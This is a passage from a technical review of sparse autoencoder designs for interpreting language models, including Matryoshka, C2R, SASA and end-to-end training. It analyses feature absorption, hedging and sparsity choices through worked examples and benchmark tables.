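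In their JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues narrowed the disagreement by training several designs on the same model, Gemma 2 9B. TopK with the auxiliary loss had few dead latents (those that fire less than once in ten million tokens), and JumpReLU had few without any special remedy. With its original loss, the gated design needed resampling, but it no longer did after the group changed the L1 penalty to weight each latent by the length of its decoder direction. These results suggest that training details affect dead latents more than the choice of activation function does.

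### Why absorption still pays

In the example from the background, "short" always occurs together with "starts with S". The clean and absorbed dictionaries both reconstruct every input perfectly, but the absorbed one has a lower expected L0 (0.3 versus 0.4). An activation function can remove the advantage of absorption only by changing one of these facts, and none of the four designs does.

The gated loss keeps the L1 penalty and applies it to the gate readings. As the parent latent gradually stops firing on "short", its gate reading there falls from 1 to 0, and the expected penalty falls linearly from 0.4 to 0.3, as before. The reconstruction from gate readings stays exact throughout, so the additional loss term doesn't increase.

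The JumpReLU penalty is λ per active latent, which comes to 0.4λ for the clean dictionary and 0.3λ for the absorbed one, so the absorbed dictionary still has the lower loss. The penalty falls in one step, when the parent latent drops below its threshold on "short", rather than gradually as it does under L1. Chanin and colleagues found absorption throughout the public Gemma Scope autoencoders, which use JumpReLU.

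With TopK and *k* = 1, the clean dictionary cannot use both latents on "short", so it has to leave out one of the two directions, which gives a squared error of 1 on a tenth of all inputs. The absorbed dictionary reconstructs those inputs perfectly with one latent. A larger *k* removes the problem in this tiny example, but in a real dictionary many features compete for the *k* places, and absorption frees a place for another feature. With BatchTopK, another input in the batch can also use the freed place, which is how absorption arose in the twelve-feature toy model described earlier.

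More accurate activation values therefore do not affect the incentive for absorption. Absorption represents two facts about an input with one latent, which every sparsity limit encourages.

### A badly chosen L0 mixes features

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that L0 has a correct value, roughly the number of features present in an average input, and that a dictionary trained with any other value learns the wrong features. Researchers who compare dictionaries along the sparsity–fidelity frontier instead treat L0 as a matter of preference, with lower values giving simpler descriptions and higher values more accurate ones.

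Their smallest demonstration uses five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each is present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature is positively correlated with the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. The researchers then started another autoencoder from this solution, set its L0 to 1.8 and continued training. It moved away from the solution, and the latent for each of the four features gained a positive component of the fifth feature but no component of the other three. When the researchers made the correlation negative, the latents gained a negative component of the fifth feature instead.

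The cause resembles hedging in the earlier examples, where the dictionary was too narrow to give every feature its own latent. Here every feature has one, but the limit on active latents keeps some from firing on inputs that contain their features. Minimizing squared error then trains the latents that do fire to supply the expected amount of the missing features. Widening the dictionary would not help, because the limit would still apply.

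A larger test had 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. When the autoencoder's L0 was also 11, it learned the features exactly. At an L0 of 18, some latents were wrong but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent contained parts of other features.

The reconstruction errors at an L0 of 5 are the strongest evidence against the usual way of comparing designs. The autoencoder with mixed latents had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one that the researchers built from the true features and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. A frontier plot would therefore rank the correct dictionary well below the corrupted one. The researchers prove that, in their setting, whenever L0 is below the true value, some small step away from the correct dictionary lowers the expected error, so gradient descent moves away from that dictionary even if training starts there.

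Gao and colleagues had noted an extreme case of the same problem. An infinitely wide dictionary with *k* = 1 could hold a separate latent for every possible activation, so it would reconstruct perfectly but reveal no structure.

Starting training with too low an L0 can also cause errors that persist after L0 is corrected. When L0 started at 2 and gradually moved to the correct value of 11, many latents were still wrong at the end of training, whereas an autoencoder that started at 20 learned the right features.

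#### Choosing L0 for a language model

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their decoder directions should resemble each other. The proposed measure is the average absolute cosine similarity between the decoder directions of every pair of latents. In the toy model with 50 features, this average was lowest at the true L0.

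They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents at many values of L0 on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. As L0 decreased, the average similarity stayed low until L0 reached about 200, then rose sharply. The autoencoders with an L0 of about 200 also did best on a set of more than 100 tests of how well a few latents can identify a concept. Many public autoencoders, even those for large models, have an L0 below 100, and the researchers conclude that most autoencoders in use are too sparse.

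JumpReLU was less sensitive to a wrong setting. In the toy model, a wide range of penalties led to an L0 near the true value, though this used a later training recipe from Anthropic rather than the original one. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU autoencoders with a high L0 identified concepts much better than BatchTopK ones, probably because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold, while all BatchTopK latents share one. In a BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 750, the researchers saw signs that the shared threshold was too low for some latents and too high for others.

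The similarity measure is a rough guide, as its inventors acknowledge. At layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the curve is nearly flat over a long range, and its minimum is far from the L0 that scores best on the concept tests. The measure is better at detecting an L0 that is far too low than at finding the best one. It also requires training a series of autoencoders. The researchers recommend combining it with tests on labelled concepts where these exist, and think it will be most useful in fields such as biology, where labelled concepts are often unavailable.

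The first-letter study, which tested the same model, also conflicts with this result. Its latents for initial letters balanced precision and recall best at an L0 of 25 to 100, depending on the layer, well below 200. The two studies used different autoencoders and tests. The first-letter study matched each letter with a single latent, whereas some of the newer tests let a classifier combine 16 latents, which can compensate for gaps in any one of them. The best L0 may therefore depend on how many latents a user is willing to read for each concept, and a single correct value may exist only in toy models.

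Even if an L0 of 200 is only roughly right for these models, it affects how to read the original evidence for the newer designs. Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with its rivals at an L0 of 16, 32 and 64. The raters in the JumpReLU study judged latents from autoencoders with an L0 near 20, 75 and 150. Those studies also used other models or layers, where the right value may differ. But at such low settings, a better reconstruction can come from a more accurate encoder or from more thoroughly mixed latents, and readers cannot tell which from the frontier.

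## Matryoshka autoencoders: nested dictionaries against absorption

None of the new activation functions removed the incentive for absorption, but the Matryoshka autoencoder penalizes it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and trained the first few to reconstruct the input without the others. If a general latent near the front fails to fire on a case that a more specific latent further back covers, the loss increases, because part of it is computed without the specific latent. The name refers to Russian nesting dolls, since each smaller dictionary sits inside the next.

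### The nested loss

The encoder and decoder are the same as in other designs, and only the loss differs. Number the latents in order and choose several prefix lengths m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, where the last is the full width. The first m latents on their own give the reconstruction

â(m) = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + c

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent *i* and *c* is the decoder bias. Training minimises the sum of the errors at all the chosen lengths, plus the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents:

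‖a − â(m₁)‖² + ‖a − â(m₂)‖² + … + ‖a − â(mₙ)‖² + α × auxiliary loss

If the full width is the only prefix, this is the ordinary loss again.

The autoencoder computes its activations only once per input. In the BatchTopK version that Bussmann and colleagues used for Gemma 2 2B, only the largest activations across the whole batch are kept, and each prefix builds its reconstruction from the kept activations of its own latents. Latents in the first block contribute to every term of the loss, while those in the last block contribute only to the full reconstruction, which pushes widely useful concepts toward the front of the dictionary. In one dictionary of 36,864 latents, the first 2,304 (a sixteenth) supplied about 22 of the 32 latents active on an average input.

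The prefix lengths can be fixed or random. The main Gemma experiments used five fixed lengths of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Nabeshima's version draws new lengths for every batch from a truncated Pareto distribution, which favours short prefixes, and always includes the full dictionary. In principle, random lengths give a smoother hierarchy because the boundaries between blocks keep moving. In a comparison on Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 latents, random lengths scored about the same as fixed ones overall, but slightly worse in probing and in removing unwanted correlations. They may also complicate training across several GPUs, so the main experiments used fixed lengths.

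The parent–child example from the background ("starts with S" on 30% of inputs, "short" on 10%) shows how the extra terms work. In this simplified version, the prefix contains only the parent latent, the two feature directions are perpendicular unit vectors, every active latent has activation 1, and there is no decoder bias. The loss weights the prefix error by *w* and adds λ for each active latent.

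In the clean dictionary, the prefix reconstructs the parent everywhere and misses the child on 10% of inputs, so its expected squared error is 0.1. In the absorbed dictionary, the parent latent is silent on those inputs. The prefix then misses both directions, and the error is 0.2. Absorption adds 0.1*w* to the loss and saves 0.1λ, so it pays only if λ is larger than *w*. An ordinary autoencoder has *w* = 0, and absorption pays at any λ. (In BatchTopK, the value of the freed place takes the role of λ.)

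The protection depends on a prefix boundary between the two latents. If parent and child are both among the first 2,048, every prefix that includes one includes the other, and the loss penalizes absorption no more than before. The parent also has to come first, which isn't guaranteed. Suppose the child's direction were three times as strong as the parent's. A prefix with the parent but not the child would then have an error of 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. A prefix with a single latent for "short" that writes both directions would miss only the inputs where the parent appears alone, for an error of 0.2. That latent would come first, and the parent latent after it could stay inactive on "short" without increasing the error.

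### What the original experiments found

Bussmann and colleagues first tested artificial data, where the true features are known. They arranged features in a tree, so that each child could appear only with its parent, and gave every feature its own direction in a 20-dimensional space. In an ordinary autoencoder with one latent per feature, parent latents sometimes stayed off when their children were present. A Matryoshka autoencoder of the same size, trained with ten random prefixes per batch, kept the parent latents on in these cases. Its decoder directions closely matched the true features, apart from small overlaps between latents.

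They then trained ordinary autoencoders of six sizes, from 30 to 10,000 latents, on a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, to see what happens to a concept as the dictionary grows. In the 300-latent autoencoder, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In the 1,000-latent autoencoder, the closest match no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own latent. A Matryoshka autoencoder with about 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity kept a general latent for female words alongside separate ones for "Lily" and "Sue". The example is hand-picked, but it shows absorption outside spelling, in a looser hierarchy than that between a letter and the words that start with it.

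The large test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The group trained five Matryoshka autoencoders with 65,536 latents, at L0 values from 20 to 320, on 500 million tokens. They compared these with autoencoders of six other designs from SAEBench, trained with the same data order and settings. At an L0 of 40, the results against BatchTopK were as follows.

| Measure at L0 = 40 | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
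| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance of the activations explained | 70% | 72% |

The drop in absorption is very large for a loss of two percentage points in reconstruction. Some loss is expected, because absorption lets a dictionary use fewer active features. The effect on Gemma's predictions was even smaller, and at higher L0 the model predicted text about as well from Matryoshka reconstructions as from those of the other designs.

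The group also compared each latent's decoder direction with the most similar one elsewhere in the dictionary, and the average similarity was much lower for Matryoshka than for the other designs. In a second test, they trained a small autoencoder on the decoder directions, allowing it about four active latents per direction. Such an autoencoder can reconstruct the directions well if many of them share components. In the largest dictionaries they tested this way, it explained 55% of the variance among BatchTopK's directions and 42% among Matryoshka's. Matryoshka latents therefore have less in common with each other, though the 42% suggests that they still share a good deal.

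Three further tests measured whether the latents are useful. In the probing test, a classifier tried to recognise a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from the single most relevant latent. Across 35 such tasks, Matryoshka did better than BatchTopK at every L0 and better than all the other designs at lower L0s. The other two tests erase concepts by switching latents off. One uses a classifier that has learned to confuse two properties, such as gender and profession, and measures whether removing the gender latents makes it judge profession correctly. The other measures whether removing the latents for one class harms the classifier on that class without affecting the others. Matryoshka clearly outperformed all six other designs on both erasure tests.

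Matryoshka autoencoders also kept their advantage as dictionaries grew. From about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, they improved or stayed level on almost every measure, while other designs often got worse. This matters because widening the dictionary is the natural way to reduce hedging, but it had also tended to increase absorption.

Matryoshka did no better than the older designs on models trained only to play chess or Othello, where researchers can list the features of a board position, and it did slightly worse at an L0 above about 150. Bussmann and colleagues suspect this is because the chess model is small, with activations of only 512 dimensions. Matryoshka and BatchTopK scored about the same on automated ratings of how well a short description predicts a latent's activity. Training with five prefixes took about 50% longer.

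The number of prefixes has a moderate effect. With three instead of five, reconstruction improved and absorption got worse, so the autoencoder behaved more like an ordinary one. Ten prefixes reduced absorption slightly further but made the model's predictions and the automated ratings considerably worse. The boundary argument roughly predicts this tradeoff, since more boundaries protect more parent–child pairs, but each one requires another incomplete dictionary to reconstruct the whole input.

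### The cost: hedging in the inner levels

Hedging occurs when a dictionary has too few latents to represent every feature. The first 2,048 latents of a Matryoshka autoencoder have to reconstruct activations that contain far more features than that, and Chanin and colleagues point out that these latents act as a narrow autoencoder would. This innermost level is in the range of widths where they had measured the most hedging.

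The worked example shows the effect. Keep the same assumptions, but let the parent latent write the parent's direction plus a share *x* of the child's. On the 10% of inputs with both features, the prefix now misses only 1 − *x* of the child. On the 20% with the parent alone, it wrongly adds *x*. The prefix error is 0.1(1 − x)² + 0.2x². In the full dictionary, the child latent can supply the missing 1 − *x*, so the only error left there is the 0.2x² from the parent-alone inputs. The total, with weight *w* on the prefix, is

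0.2x² + w(0.1(1 − x)² + 0.2x²)

and it is lowest at

x = 0.1w / (0.3w + 0.2)

At *w* = 1 the parent latent takes on a fifth of the child's direction.

| Dictionary (w = 1) | Error of the full reconstruction | Error of the prefix | L0 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 + 0.4λ |
| Absorbed | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 + 0.3λ |
| Hedged, x = 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.072 | 0.4 | 0.08 + 0.4λ |

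In this example, the clean dictionary never has the lowest loss. When *w* is 0, a dictionary with absorption has a lower loss, and when *w* is above 0, one with some hedging does, so the nested loss replaces absorption with hedging. As *w* grows, the share approaches a third, the probability that the child is present given the parent.

The small overlaps in the toy experiment may be traces of hedging. The absorption score wouldn't detect it, because a hedged parent latent fires on all the inputs it should, if anything a little too strongly. So the fall in the score from 0.49 to 0.05 is good evidence that parent latents no longer miss inputs they should fire on, but it doesn't measure how pure the latents are.

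Chanin and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off between absorption and hedging with four features in a 50-dimensional space. The parent feature was present in a quarter of inputs, and each of its three child features appeared in 15% of those inputs. They trained autoencoders with four latents, starting from the correct solution, and put a single latent in the inner level. With an ordinary loss, the parent latent's encoder acquired negative components of all three children, which is absorption. When they then trained the inner level on its own error alone, which is equivalent to giving that level infinite weight, the components became positive, which is hedging.

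A side experiment by Bussmann and colleagues fits this account, although they ran it for another reason. They blocked the larger reconstructions from influencing the earlier latents, so that each block learned independently of later blocks. Absorption improved at low L0, but probing, the removal of unwanted correlations and the model's predictions all got worse. We would expect such losses if the inner levels hedge more when the outer levels can't influence them.

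For language models, the evidence that Matryoshka training increases hedging is indirect. Chanin and colleagues inferred it from how hedging changes with width and from the toy model. Their measurements on Gemma show only how the benchmark scores change with the weight of the inner levels.

### Balancing the two faults

In the worked example, a smaller *w* reduces hedging. At *w* = 0.25 the parent latent includes only 9% of the child's direction, but absorption starts to lower the loss once λ exceeds roughly 0.27. Chanin and colleagues built this adjustment into the balanced Matryoshka autoencoder, which multiplies each level's error by its own weight β.

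They rely on the two faults causing opposite errors in the encoder, which can nearly cancel at the right weight. The worked example leaves this out because it fixes every active latent at strength 1. In the toy model with three equally common children, β = 0.25 gave an almost perfect dictionary.

The cancellation is less exact when the children differ in frequency. When the children had probabilities of 2%, 20% and 50% given the parent, the best single weight was about 0.17, which left some absorption of the rarest child and some hedging of the most common one. Real concepts have children of many different frequencies, so one weight per level can only be a compromise. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, but they haven't built this.

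The experiments on Gemma 2 2B used BatchTopK autoencoders with levels of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents and an L0 of 40. The outermost level had a loss weight of 1, and each inner level had the weight of the next level out times a constant multiplier. A multiplier of 0 gives an ordinary autoencoder, and a multiplier of 1 gives the standard Matryoshka loss. Each setting had ten training runs, so that differences between random starts wouldn't be mistaken for effects of the multiplier. One new test covered parts of speech, such as prepositions and determiners, because concepts this general should sit in the innermost level and be most affected by both faults.

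A multiplier of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level a weight of 0.32, did better than either extreme on probing, on feature splitting and on switching off one class without harming the others, and absorption stayed low. But the removal of unwanted correlations kept improving at higher multipliers. Both erasure tests, switching off a class and removing correlations, are supposed to measure how well latents separate concepts, and Chanin and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the two disagree. Until someone explains this, the tests are weak evidence about hedging in particular.

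Bussmann and colleagues had also tried unequal weights and decided against them. Their variant, which weighted each level by the number of latents it adds, matched BatchTopK on the model's predictions but did worse than equal weighting on absorption and on removing unwanted correlations. The two findings can be reconciled, because a mild reduction in the inner levels' weight can help even if a steep one brings absorption back. With the five levels of the main experiment, this variant would give the innermost level about a seventeenth of the outermost level's weight, far below the 0.32 that worked best for Chanin and colleagues. Both groups also found that removing unwanted correlations works best when the inner levels are heavily weighted.

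The best multiplier probably depends on the sizes of the levels. An innermost level of 128 latents is one-sixteenth the size of the one Bussmann and colleagues used, so it should hedge more and gain more from a lower weight. Neither group tested models larger than Gemma 2 2B. A multiplier of 0.75 is a sensible starting value, but it needs checking on the task at hand.

### Penalising similar latents instead

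Other researchers have tried to stop absorption without nested dictionaries. When a child latent absorbs its parent, its decoder direction moves toward the parent's. In the worked example, the cosine similarity between the two directions rises from 0 to 0.71. OrtSAE (Korznikov et al., 2025) penalises the similarity between each latent's decoder direction and its closest neighbour's.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, object that this approaches absorption only through the decoder, whereas the fault shows in which latents fire. Their penalty also takes account of the activations. For each latent, it finds the latent with the most similar decoder direction and computes

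ρ² × (‖Z₁‖ + ‖Z₂‖)

where ρ is the cosine similarity (or zero, if that is negative) and ‖Z₁‖ is the square root of the sum of the first latent's squared activations over the whole batch. ‖Z₂‖ is the same for its neighbour.

Summing over the batch before taking the root changes which dictionary has the lower penalty. For 100 inputs in the proportions of the example, the clean dictionary's parent latent fires at strength 1 on 30 inputs and its child latent at strength 1 on 10, so the norms are √30 and √10 and add up to 8.6. In the absorbed dictionary, with all decoder directions of length one, the parent latent fires at strength 1 on 20 inputs and the child latent at √2 on 10. Both norms are √20, for a sum of 8.9. The L1 penalty, as the background showed, is lower for the absorbed dictionary.

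Minimizing the sum of norms alone would still leave partial absorption. In this example the sum is lowest, at about 8.3, when the child latent has taken over 41% of the parent's activation. Jin and colleagues derived the general formula for this turning point, which approaches zero when the parent's activity without the child is much greater than the child's own. Among 4,555 absorption pairs in their trained autoencoders, the median ratio of the two was about 82 (in squared activation), which puts the turning point near 10%. In 88% of the pairs, absorption exceeded the pair's own turning point, so reducing it toward that point would lower the sum of norms. Removing the remaining absorption depends on the factor ρ², which makes the penalty zero when the two directions are perpendicular, whatever the activations.

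They tested the penalty on top of BatchTopK, again with 65,536 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at L0 values from 60 to 120. C2R had less absorption and splitting than plain BatchTopK or OrtSAE, with no measurable loss of reconstruction. Matryoshka had even less absorption and splitting, but it was the only design that made the model's predictions worse. C2R had the least similar decoder directions, followed closely by OrtSAE, as expected since both train directly on that similarity. On the two erasure tests, C2R scored about the same as Matryoshka and better than the others.

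Jin and colleagues describe C2R as the best design for reducing absorption, both in repeat runs with five random seeds and on the larger models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B. For Gemma, this agrees with their main comparison only if the ranking excludes Matryoshka. The safer reading is that Matryoshka removes more absorption, while C2R loses less reconstruction quality.

Neither similarity penalty requires a small group of latents to reconstruct the input on its own, so neither should add to hedging the way a prefix does. However, Jin and colleagues did not measure hedging. Their penalty also risks pushing apart or merging the latents for distinct concepts that have similar directions in the model itself. When the researchers removed ρ², or applied the penalty to all pairs instead of nearest neighbours, absorption fell sharply but reconstruction became much worse.

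### Subspaces, and a test beyond spelling

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, question the assumption, shared by all the designs so far, that a feature is a single direction. In Mistral-7B, the activations for the twelve months form a ring, which needs at least two dimensions. An ordinary autoencoder that can activate only one latent for the ring has to cover it with many directions, each correct for a short stretch.

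The SASA autoencoder arranges latents in groups and enforces sparsity by keeping only the groups with the largest overall activation on each input. Latents inside an active group can take any value without counting further against the sparsity limit, so absorbing one latent's feature into another in the same group doesn't improve sparsity. A further penalty shrinks the dimensions that a group doesn't need. The incentive for absorption should remain when parent and child latents are in different groups, since dropping a group still frees a place for another.

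Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka on GPT-2 small. All four had 24,576 decoder directions and about 120 active values per token, which for SASA meant 20 active groups of six. Besides the first-letter test, they measured absorption in ordinary text for ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals. These concepts fill part of a gap in the earlier evidence, which came almost entirely from spelling.

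| GPT-2 small, three seeds | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absorption in concept families | 52.7% | 55.2% | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Prediction quality kept (100% = original model) | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Automated interpretability score | 86.3% | 87.7% | 88.4% | 83.2% |

Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK on the concept families is small, far smaller than the tenfold difference that Bussmann and colleagues found for first letters. On first letters, Matryoshka had no lead in Dalili and Mahdavi's comparison. They report that BatchTopK had the lowest full-absorption rate of the three older designs, at 21.4%, so Matryoshka's rate was at least that high. SASA's rate was 8.7%.

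Several differences from the original setting could explain this. GPT-2 small is a much smaller model, the dictionary is less than half as wide, and an L0 of 120 puts less pressure on each latent than an L0 of 40. The choice of prefix lengths could also matter, since a parent and child in the same block are not protected from absorption. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the 0.05 on Gemma holds for every model and concept.

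SASA's advantage should also be discounted somewhat. In the concept-family test, Dalili and Mahdavi scored each group of six SASA directions as one unit but scored ordinary latents individually, and a larger unit can cover more of a family. When they cut the groups from six directions to two, SASA's family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to Matryoshka's 46.4%. First-letter absorption, for which they scored single latents in every design, rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%, so unit size doesn't explain SASA's gain on that test. The training set-ups also differed, because SASA received normalised activations and the other designs did not.

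A different test limited every design to six directions. The researchers selected the units that best detect a family, such as the weekdays, and trained a classifier to identify which member was present from those units. SASA reached 86.2% accuracy, and BatchTopK, the best of the others, reached 68.9%. But a group is harder to describe than a latent, as the lower interpretability score in the table suggests. A user who finds the group for months still has to work out how the months are arranged inside it, and Dalili and Mahdavi often did this by hand.

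## End-to-end training: optimising for the model's output

All the designs so far train their latents to reconstruct an activation, whether or not the model uses everything in it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that this is the wrong goal, because squared error favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, which may matter little to the model's predictions. End-to-end training instead scores an autoencoder by how much the model's output changes when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

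### What reconstruction error misses

Suppose an activation contains two independent features and the dictionary has room for one latent. The first feature has a variance of 9, but the later layers don't use it. The second has a variance of 1, and the model's predictions depend on it. Leaving out the first feature adds 9 to the squared error and leaving out the second adds 1, so training to minimise squared error keeps the first and discards the only feature that affects the predictions.

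Dictionaries keep splitting features into finer ones as they grow, so they can use almost any number of latents for distinctions that may not matter to the model's output. This would be less of a problem if activations contained a small, fixed set of features, because a large enough dictionary would find them all. Inspecting the latents won't reveal the problem either because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a feature that is easy to describe in words may not be one the network uses.

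Braun and colleagues found a clear case in GPT-2 small of an ordinary autoencoder reproducing information that barely affects the model's output. Before layer 10, the activations vary most along a direction dominated by huge values at the first position of a text. At all other positions, the researchers replaced the component along this direction with the one from an unrelated text. The output barely changed, and it changed less than for any other of the 30 directions with the most variance. The ordinary autoencoder still reproduced this component faithfully, and 593 of its latents formed a cluster pointing partly away from the direction. An end-to-end autoencoder had two latents in the same region.

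### Two losses

Braun and colleagues freeze the language model, insert the autoencoder at one layer and pass its reconstruction through the remaining layers. If *y* is the model's original distribution over next tokens and ŷ the distribution with the autoencoder in place, the loss is

KL(ŷ, y) + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. The second term is the usual L1 penalty. The loss does not compare the reconstruction with the activation it replaces.

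That leaves room for a shortcut. The reconstruction could produce the right output by a different route, for instance by exploiting a transformation in a later layer that the model normally uses for something else. The latents would then describe a computation that the model doesn't perform. To discourage this, a second version adds the errors at later layers:

β × (sum of ‖aₖ − âₖ‖² over the later layers k)

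Here aₖ is the original activation at layer k and âₖ is the one that results from the reconstruction. The sum leaves out the autoencoder's own layer, so the autoencoder can still drop whatever the later layers don't use. However, later activations also contain variation that the model doesn't need, so matching them can bring back some less important features.

### Results on GPT-2 small

The main experiments used the residual stream before layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small. Each autoencoder had a ReLU encoder, an L1 penalty and 46,080 latents, and was trained on about 410 million tokens. The table compares autoencoders that raise the model's prediction loss by similar amounts. "Output only" refers to the first of the two losses above, and "downstream" to the second.

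| Layer | Training | L0 | Live latents | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ordinary | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | output only | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | downstream | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | output only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | ordinary | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | output only | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
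| 10 | downstream | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

Both end-to-end versions needed roughly half as many active latents as ordinary training, or fewer, to reach the same prediction loss. At equal L0, between 50 and 300 at layer 6, they raised the loss by less than 45% as much as ordinary training did. They took two to three and a half times as long to train, but extra compute doesn't seem to explain the gain, since giving the ordinary autoencoder 76,800 latents or twice the data brought no noticeable improvement. A few runs on a million-parameter model trained on children's stories showed the same pattern.

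The counts of live latents are weaker evidence. Braun and colleagues treat a low count as an advantage because it means a smaller dictionary explains the same behaviour. But when they matched autoencoders by L0 at layer 6, the output-only version had more live latents than the ordinary one (25,000 against 21,000), and only the downstream version had fewer (15,000). The count also depends partly on training settings, since they found that a higher learning rate reduces it for every kind of training while barely worsening the frontier.

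They compared the interpretability of the downstream version with that of ordinary training, using about 200 latents per autoencoder. GPT-4 Turbo explained each latent from five examples, and GPT-3.5 Turbo used the explanation to predict the latent's activations. At similar L0, the scores didn't differ measurably at any layer. At similar prediction loss, the downstream latents scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, with no clear difference at layer 10. In that second comparison, the ordinary autoencoders had about twice the L0, which may account for some of the gap. Like the earlier ratings, these scores wouldn't reveal absorption.

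### How the latents differ

The worry about shortcuts was justified. The output-only autoencoder changed activations at every later layer much more than an ordinary one did. Two output-only autoencoders trained with different random seeds also learned quite different latents, although they performed about equally well. Many dictionaries can apparently produce the same output, so a latent from one is poor evidence about the model's own features. The downstream version fixed most of this, since its errors in later layers and the stability of its latents across seeds were both close to those of ordinary training.

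Both end-to-end losses made shrinkage worse. At layer 6, excluding the first position, reconstructions averaged 92% of the original length with ordinary training, 56% with the downstream loss and 31% with the output-only loss. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before passing it to each component, so a shrunken reconstruction can still lead to nearly the right output, and smaller activations reduce the L1 penalty. The strength of a latent in these autoencoders may therefore be a poor measure of the strength of a feature.

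Most output-only latents also had no close counterpart in the ordinary dictionary. Downstream latents were more similar to ordinary ones, but they fell into two groups, one with close matches and one with directions very unlike any in the ordinary dictionary. The average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary was 0.04 lower for downstream training than for ordinary training, and 0.166 lower for output-only training.

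Lower similarity suggests less splitting, and some examples support this. The ordinary autoencoder had separate latents for "led by", "stop by", "posted by" and many other phrases, while the downstream one had latents for "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. In another region, where latents promote sentence openers such as "However" and "Moreover", the ordinary autoencoder had 67 latents and the downstream one had three. But training on the output also moves some of the detail elsewhere. In a region devoted mostly to the marker between documents, the downstream autoencoder had 48 latents and the ordinary one had two.

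### Absorption and hedging under an output loss

Braun and colleagues did not test for absorption or hedging, which other researchers described only later, and they did not test probing or steering either. The loss gives some idea of what such tests would show.

In the "short" example, the clean and absorbed dictionaries both reconstruct the activations exactly, so the KL term and the later-layer errors are zero for both. The sparsity penalty still favours the absorbed dictionary, so end-to-end training leaves the reward for absorption unchanged.

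End-to-end training could still change how often absorption occurs. Absorption requires a narrow latent, and an output loss doesn't reward learning one for a distinction that the model ignores. However, an output loss also penalises gaps in general latents less. If the parent latent doesn't fire on "short" and no other latent supplies the missing direction, squared error rises by 0.1 on average. The output loss rises only as far as that direction affects the next-token prediction, and in ordinary text the first letter of the current word may hardly affect it. The first-letter measure wouldn't count this gap as absorption, because no other latent carries the direction, but a user's detector would still miss some words.

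*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) compares three ways of training TopK autoencoders on the same data: reconstruction error alone, end-to-end from the start, and reconstruction error followed by a short end-to-end finetune. The end-to-end loss combines the KL divergence with the reconstruction error at the autoencoder's own layer, which Braun and colleagues left out. The autoencoders trained end-to-end from the start did notably worse on absorption and several other SAEBench measures, although their effect on the model's predictions was similar.

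Karvonen suspects that a lack of shuffling may hurt some scores, because output training has to keep passages whole and each batch therefore contains many related tokens. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, since the reconstruction-only autoencoders in this comparison were trained on data in the same order. In a separate finetuning test, raising the batch from 2 passages to 32 also made little difference. He also suggests that end-to-end latents may be more faithful to the model's computation but harder to recognise with current tests. Nobody has shown this, and Chanin and colleagues call their absorption score a rough estimate. Still, the result does not support the hope that end-to-end training fixes absorption.

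For hedging, the only argument available is based on the loss itself. When errors are small, the KL divergence behaves like a squared error in which each direction is weighted by its effect on the output. If errors in B's direction count *w* times as much on every input, the expected errors of the mixed and the clean latent in the earlier hedging example are both multiplied by *w*. For any positive *w*, the mixed latent still has the lower expected error, and the best share of B is still 0.3. If B has no effect on the model's output, *w* is zero and the loss doesn't depend on how much of B the latent contains.

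Ignoring unused features could help indirectly by leaving the dictionary more latents for the others. But end-to-end autoencoders tend to run at a lower L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that too low an L0 mixes correlated features. Whether an L0 of 27 is too low depends on how many features the model's output relies on, which nobody knows.

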